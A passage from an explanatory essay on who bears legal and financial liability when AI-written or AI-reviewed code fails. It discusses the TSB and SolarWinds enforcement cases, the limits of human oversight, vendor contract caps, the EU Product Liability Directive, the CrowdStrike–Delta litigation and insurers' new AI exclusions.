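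Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in total, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). That is about 600 times the £81,620 Abarca paid, but his fine is still a lot for one person, and the damage to a career may be worse. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that another UK regulator had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and expected more fines.

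The same reasoning would readily apply to AI. If a chief information officer told the board that software was ready because an AI reviewer had approved it, without knowing how many faults that reviewer misses or what it hadn't examined, they would be in much the same position as Abarca with the letter. Testing the reviewer on planted faults would be an obvious reasonable step. A regulator might well accept an AI review from a signer who had run that test and could produce the results.

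### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

The second case, which ended very differently, involved SolarWinds, a company that sells software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers got into its systems and altered one of its products while the company's computers were assembling it. The malicious code reached customers in 2020 without appearing in the source code that SolarWinds' programmers worked on, so nobody could have found it by reviewing pull requests.

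In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. According to the SEC's complaint, Brown had signed sub-certifications about security controls that the company's executives relied on for its public reports.

The SEC also argued that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls, as *SEC Enforcement* (2025), a legal blog post, explains. If that argument had succeeded, executives' duties over accounting controls could have extended to much ordinary code. The judge rejected it in July 2024, along with most of the case. According to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), a narrow set of fraud claims about certain cybersecurity disclosures survived.

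The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle, but on November 20 the SEC dropped the case and can't bring it again. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". According to Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds*, SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, so apart from the ruling on accounting controls, the case gives little guidance to the next security chief who has to sign.

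American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that people in the industry feared regulators would use honest internal assessments as evidence, and that security chiefs would stop writing down the weaknesses they found. If they did, personal liability would make code harder to check, because the next reviewer would have no record of the known problems.

Both cases concern software from before coding agents, so neither tested how much a signer may rely on AI.

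### Is the human there to take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish named the most serious objection to all of this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, even when that person had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from an autopilot that had done most of the flying.

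A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 fits the description fairly well. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but US accident investigators also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the car drives itself.

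Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and reached a similar conclusion about government. Green argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it for good reasons. Worse, he argues, the promise of human oversight makes officials more comfortable adopting a faulty algorithm and shifts responsibility from whoever chose it to the employee who uses it.

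An engineer who has to review three times as much code in the same hours is still the person who merged it. The company gets software faster and has a named person to blame. Requiring extra sign-off after outages, as Amazon reportedly did in March, raises the same concern if the senior engineers get no extra time to read the code.

Decent evidence supports one half of the objection, that people are often poor at overseeing machines. Green draws on a large body of research, and the experiments on code review also support this claim for complex changes. The other half, that those people are then unfairly blamed, depends more on case histories like Elish's, which show that this happens but can't show how often. The Abarca case doesn't fit this pattern well, since Abarca had the authority to demand better evidence from SABIS and had earlier been instrumental in postponing the move.

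One argument for holding signers liable is that it gives them a reason to get better checks. An executive who could lose a job or pay a fine will ask for more tests, an independent review or a later launch date. On this view, the signer doesn't have to understand the code, just as a building's owner can insist on a structural engineer without understanding steel.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from auditing, where the work is also hard for outsiders to judge. The UK began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally, not just in the firm's name. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared audits before and after the change. Audit quality improved by several measures, and fees rose. Both results fit the reply that signing makes checking better but more expensive. Other things may have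 changed at the same time, although Carcello and Li also compared the UK results with those from countries that had no such requirement.

The US later chose a weaker rule that requires audit firms to disclose the partner's name but doesn't require the partner to sign. In *What's in a Name?* (2019), Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no clear improvement in audit quality. Perhaps signing personally affects people in a way that being named in a database doesn't, or perhaps US partners were already under so much pressure that the rule added nothing.

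*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, describes an older experiment that is closer to reviewing a machine's work. Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from trusting the aid than those who were not accountable. So accountability can make people check more, but these students had other instruments that showed the right answer and enough time to look at them. A reviewer with half an hour to read 2,000 unfamiliar lines has neither a source that shows the right answer nor enough time to check.

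The disagreement over liability seems to come down to how much control the signer has over the checks. Liability improves checking when the signer can change how it is done, but otherwise it mostly shifts blame. A chief information officer controls a budget and can delay a launch. An engineer with 40 agent-written changes in the queue usually has neither power, and can respond to the threat of punishment only by reading more slowly, which the company may not allow.

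The incentive is imperfect even for executives. The company pays for the checks while the executive personally pays the fine, so a nervous signer may order far more checking than the risk justifies, or may order paperwork instead. A thick file of sub-certifications can help prove that somebody took reasonable steps, and it costs much less than a second team of testers. The *Final Notice* on TSB is encouraging on this point because the regulator examined what the attestation was based on.

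Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the people assigned to oversee it can do so. A software company could do the same before it makes anyone sign for AI-written code. It could give the proposed signer a normal day's changes with some faults planted among them, and count how many the signer misses. If the signer misses most of them, the company should reduce the load, pay for a different kind of check, or have someone more senior sign instead, preferably whoever decided how much code the agents would write.

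## Who bears the loss when checked code fails?

A loss stays with whoever suffers it unless a contract, a law or an insurance policy moves it to somebody else. These usually don't require anyone to work out which of several reviewers missed the fault. Who bears the loss depends more on who agreed to what, what kind of harm occurred, and who has the money to pay.

### Contracts between companies

Suppose the online shop's discount fault costs it $500,000 over a holiday weekend. The shop pays $30,000 a year for its AI reviewer, and the reviewer's vendor pays an AI laboratory $10,000 a year for the model behind it. If both contracts limit damages to the last 12 months' fees, the shop can recover at most $30,000 from the vendor, or 6% of its loss, and the vendor can recover at most $10,000 from the laboratory. The shop bears the other $470,000 even if it proves that the vendor broke the contract.

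Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers had a cap of this kind. They also excluded indirect losses and left customers to decide whether the output suited their purpose and when a person should review it. The companies therefore took on very little of the risk that the code was wrong. Both took on much of the risk that it was copied, by promising, with conditions, to defend customers against copyright claims over the output.

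There is a fair argument for capping vendors' liability. If one in every 100,000 AI reviews misses a fault that costs $10 million, the expected loss is $100 a review, five times the price of a $20 review. The customer also knows whether the code runs a hobby website or a hospital, which the vendor can't tell, and can limit the damage with staged releases and backups.

Stanford Law School points out that these contracts have hardly changed even though the product has. Companies developed "as is" clauses for software that engineers had written, tested and reviewed, and the same clauses now cover software that no human has read. Customers could ask how a software factory like StrongDM's checked its product, but no industry standard defines what satisfaction score is good enough, so most buyers couldn't judge the answer.

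The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its satisfaction scores or the accuracy of its replicas. It adds that nobody has done so, partly because investors would see such a warranty as voluntarily taking on liability. A warranty promising only that 97% of test runs would satisfy a user wouldn't cover a disastrous failure among the other 3%.

### Strict liability in Europe

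The rules differ for people who are injured. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability, a duty to compensate for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. It counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. According to an explanatory note in the pre-publication text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the definition of a product includes cloud software and AI systems but not "the mere source code of software".

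Suppose a coding agent writes an update for a home heating system, an AI reviewer approves it, and the update disables a safety cutoff and starts a fire. A tenant's claim would go roughly like this.

1. The tenant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and review records, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
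2. The tenant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically do.
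4. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the tenant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. A tenant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under strict liability, the tenant doesn't have to identify the reviewer who missed the fault or show that any reviewer was careless. Stanford Law School has raised the concern that existing frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. Strict liability largely avoids this problem, because a careful review doesn't excuse a defective product and the tenant doesn't have to prove that nobody reviewed it.

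The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by blaming someone else. If several companies are liable, the tenant can demand the full amount from any of them, and no contract can limit what they owe the tenant. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the tenant can also sue the importer.

The maker of a defective component is liable too, but an AI reviewer probably isn't a component, because the definition covers things integrated into the product or connected to it. The heating company would then have to pay the tenant and try to recover the money from the reviewer's vendor, whose contract caps its liability. Courts haven't yet decided how the directive treats coding agents whose output ends up in the product.

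### A fault nobody could have found

Under the development risk defense, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This defense probably wouldn't help much with an AI-written fault that five reviewers missed. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced accessible at the time, not what the particular manufacturer knew. If an ordinary test or a better AI reviewer would have exposed the fault, then it could have been discovered, even though the five reviewers missed it.

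As AI reviewers improve, the defense should get harder to use. A 2026 model may easily find a fault that was practically invisible in 2024, and a manufacturer that can still issue updates generally remains responsible for the safety of its software. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by failing to provide necessary safety updates.

### Open-source software

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who contributes to a public project isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds the volunteer's code into its product is. The exclusion doesn't cover open-source software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data used for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

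A company that ships an open-source library is therefore responsible for code that its own staff may never have read. It has no product liability claim against the volunteer who wrote it, and its coding agent may have chosen the library.

Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that the new product liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act to small businesses that build software. Januschewsky, who works in communications, builds tools with Claude Code and plans to start testing an email app with outside users in mid-December. People don't put such a tool on the market unless they offer it to customers, but then it counts no matter how little of the code they wrote.

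### What the directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| What happens | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Faulty heating software burns down a flat | Yes, for injuries and private belongings |
| An update destroys family photos that have no backup | Yes, for the financial loss, such as the cost of recovering them |
| An update destroys files that a freelancer uses for work | No |
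| A shop charges a customer twice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An app leaks private messages | Not for the leak itself, though data protection law may help |
| A software failure stops a factory for a day | No, because the factory's owner is a company and lost only money |

So neither of the running examples, the discount fault and the wrong payslip, would normally lead to a claim under the directive. The victims would have to use contract law or other national rules. The directive deals well with who is liable for dangerous software, but when business software fails, the harm is usually financial.

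### Which countries have adopted it?

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on October 8, and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it applies from December 9. Austria had only a ministry draft as of December 4, according to Januschewsky. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on January 1, 2027, about three weeks late.

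The delays matter because a directive doesn't by itself give people a claim against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, somebody hurt by new software may have to rely for now on the old law, which was less clear about whether software alone was a product.

National laws will also differ on some points. Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that keep the development risk defense, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out, which would let a Finnish court hold a manufacturer liable for a fault that nobody could have found.

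The European Commission had also proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back.

### Lost money in the United States

US law also has strict product liability, mostly at state level, but courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The economic loss rule is a more important obstacle for business software. In most states, a company that has lost only money because a product failed generally can't sue under product liability or ordinary negligence, and has to rely on its contract.

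The US Supreme Court gave the reasoning in a 1986 shipping case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval*. Commercial buyers can bargain over warranties and pay more for better protection. This argument makes sense for an airline with a legal department, but less so for a small shop that clicks "accept" on standard terms, and it doesn't help outsiders, who had no chance to bargain.

Companies that want to escape a liability cap therefore look for claims that the contract can't exclude. Many states won't enforce a cap against claims of fraud or gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake). In those claims, how a company checked its code can matter a lot.

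### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. AI-written code wasn't the cause, but the case shows how several checks failing together can cause damage far beyond a company's customers.

CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, describes a chain of failures.

1. CrowdStrike had defined a new type of detection rule with 21 inputs, but the code that ran these rules supplied only 20.
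2. The tests didn't expose the mismatch, because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to look at it.
3. The July update was the first to need a particular value there. An automatic validator approved the update because it also assumed that there would be 21 inputs.
4. The program didn't check that the 21st input existed before trying to read it, so it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows.
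5. CrowdStrike sent updates of this kind to all customers at once instead of in stages.

The tests and the validator missed the same error, so passing both was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A staged release would have limited the damage without anyone having to notice the mismatch.

A court doesn't have to divide the loss among these five failures, because they all happened inside one company, CrowdStrike. There would be no sensible way to divide it anyway, since fixing any one of them would probably have prevented the outage or made it far smaller. It is harder to decide how much of the loss was due to CrowdStrike and how much to its customers' own systems.

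Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and was by far the hardest-hit US airline, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and its refusal to accept help. Fortune (2024) reported that the US transportation department was investigating why Delta took longer to recover than other airlines.

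In an August 2024 letter, CrowdStrike's lawyers wrote that its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. If so, Delta could recover less than 2% of its claimed loss. Delta sued that October, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit. An expert quoted in Security Management warned that such caps can leave a customer with "a nominal victory in court" that costs more than it brings in.

Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, and of computer trespass for allegedly sending the update to its computers through an unauthorized back door after Delta had declined automatic updates. On May 16, 2025, a Georgia judge let both claims go ahead. She noted that proper testing could have prevented the error, according to Devdiscourse's *Delta vs. CrowdStrike*. She did not decide whether Delta was right, and AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes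 her reference to the "indulgent standards" that apply at this stage of the case.

ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* reports that the judge dismissed claims that CrowdStrike had misled Delta before it renewed its contract. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge also dismissed the product liability claim and suggests that the contract will cap any damages. Whether the cap applies may matter more to both sides than any finding about the tests. After another court dismissed a lawsuit by CrowdStrike's investors, SecurityWeek described the Delta dispute as still open.

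Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court dismissed their class action in June 2025 because federal airline law overrides state claims related to airline services. Some passengers also sued Delta. Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that a judge revived some of their claims in January.

Europe's new directive wouldn't have changed much here. Delta couldn't have claimed under it because Delta is a company, and a passenger who missed a connection lost time and money but wasn't injured. A patient hurt because a hospital's computers crashed could have had a claim.

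### What insurance covers

Companies can buy protection that their suppliers won't give them. The main policies cover different parts of a software failure.

- **Cyber insurance** typically pays for responding to an incident, restoring data and lost income while systems are down. Some policies cover only attacks, so a company also needs cover for "system failure" if it wants protection from a bad update.
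- **Technology errors and omissions insurance**, a form of professional liability cover, pays when a software company's customers claim that its product or service failed them.
- **General liability insurance** mainly covers injuries and physical damage.
- **Directors and officers insurance** covers claims against a company's leaders, for example by investors.

Jones Day (2026) notes that existing policies may cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, including lost income when a logistics platform fails. But an insurer may dispute a claim for years. A computer failure in July 2016 cost Southwest Airlines about $77 million, and the airline was still in court with one of its insurers in January 2026. Crowell & Moring explain that a judge sided with the airline that month over the meaning of "but for" in the policy.

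The limit on an insurance policy can matter as much as its wording. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that cyber policies would pay only 10% to 20% of that loss.

### The AI exclusions of 2026

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists code among generative AI's outputs. By July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

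Some insurers go further, with "absolute" exclusions that remove cover whenever the use or development of AI is involved, according to Lathrop GPM. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing their cyber, professional and directors' policies separately, so a loss could be covered by none of them.

The standard exclusion applies to losses "arising out of" generative AI. At a company where AI writes 75% of new code, that could describe almost any software failure. It could also lead to a long dispute over whether a person or AI wrote the faulty line, which is hard to settle if programmers often don't record their use of AI, as happened in Linux.

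Policyholders have some protection in disputes over AI exclusions. US insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies, and ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that courts tend to read exclusions narrowly. An insurer may also have to defend a company against a lawsuit that mixes AI and non-AI claims.

A few insurers, however, do cover AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI. It tests the system before insuring it. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard and audits.

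### Do insurers ask how code was reviewed?

Insurers usually ask applicants for cyber insurance about logins, backups and security updates. They often ask technology companies about quality control and whether customer contracts cap liability. There is little sign that they routinely ask whether a person or an AI reviewed the code, or what share of faults the reviewer misses. Stanford Law School says that software made without human review doesn't appear in any underwriting model.

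If insurers start asking about code review, companies will need to answer carefully. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued an electronics company that had said on its policy application that it required a second login step everywhere the form asked about one. Travelers alleged that this was untrue, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. A company that ticked "a human reviews every change" while its engineers approved code unread could lose its coverage when it needed to make a claim.

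### Can a price replace an inspection?

In theory, insurance could spare customers from having to inspect code. If insurers charged $10,000 a year to cover one company's software and $100,000 to cover a similar company's, a buyer could learn a lot from the prices. But to set those prices, insurers would need to know which companies have more failures.

Suppose an insurer covers 300 companies that use only AI review, and none makes a claim in the first year. The true chance of a claim could still be as high as about 1% a year. If a claim costs $5 million, a fair price for covering one company for a year could be anywhere from almost nothing to $50,000. The insurer would need to track two groups of about 2,300 companies for a year to tell a 1% claim rate from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence, and by then many of the companies would be using different models.

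Shared misses create a worse problem. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million.

| | Average yearly claims | What the insurer must be ready for |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop fails independently | 10 | Rarely more than 20 claims, or $20 million |
| All shops use one AI reviewer and fail together | 10 | 1,000 claims in one year, or $1 billion |

The average loss is the same, but the second insurer would probably see no claims for decades and then go bankrupt. Until then, its clean record would make it look safer than it was. The CrowdStrike outage was a milder version of this, since one company's mistake hit thousands of others on the same morning. This may be one reason insurers prefer to exclude AI rather than guess at a price.

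Without loss records, insurers can test the software or its reviewers instead, as Armilla does. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, similarly inspected the boilers it insured. An insurer could plant faults in a customer's code and base the premium on how many the customer's reviewers caught. Others could then use the premium to judge the quality of the review, but only because the insurer had tested it.

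### Losses that nobody can pay

A company can't pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyzes how this limit affects incentives.

Suppose the one-person payroll service has $200,000 in assets, and each year there's a 1% chance of a fault that would cost its clients $10 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the owner can lose only $200,000, so the owner's expected loss is $2,000. A $20,000 review that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50,000 but save the owner only $1,000 on average, so an owner who thought only about money would skip it.

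Requiring the owner to buy $10 million of insurance would get the clients paid, and the review would be worth buying if it lowered the premium by more than $20,000. But if the insurer can't tell reviewed code from unreviewed code, the review won't lower the premium, and the owner still has no reason to pay for it. Rules that require checks before a product goes on sale, like those in the Cyber Resilience Act, don't depend on the maker's wealth in the same way, though a nearly bankrupt company has little to fear from a fine either.

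Another approach is to make a richer company, the AI laboratory, share the liability. If laboratories had to pay for some of the damage their coding agents cause, they would have a strong reason to reduce faults across millions of customers at once. They would also raise their prices, and customers who knew that a laboratory would pay might check the code less.

The EU directive allows but doesn't require countries to use or create compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", for injured people who find nobody to sue, or only a bankrupt company. A country could fund a scheme with a levy on software companies, but a flat levy would charge companies that check their code carefully as much as those that don't.
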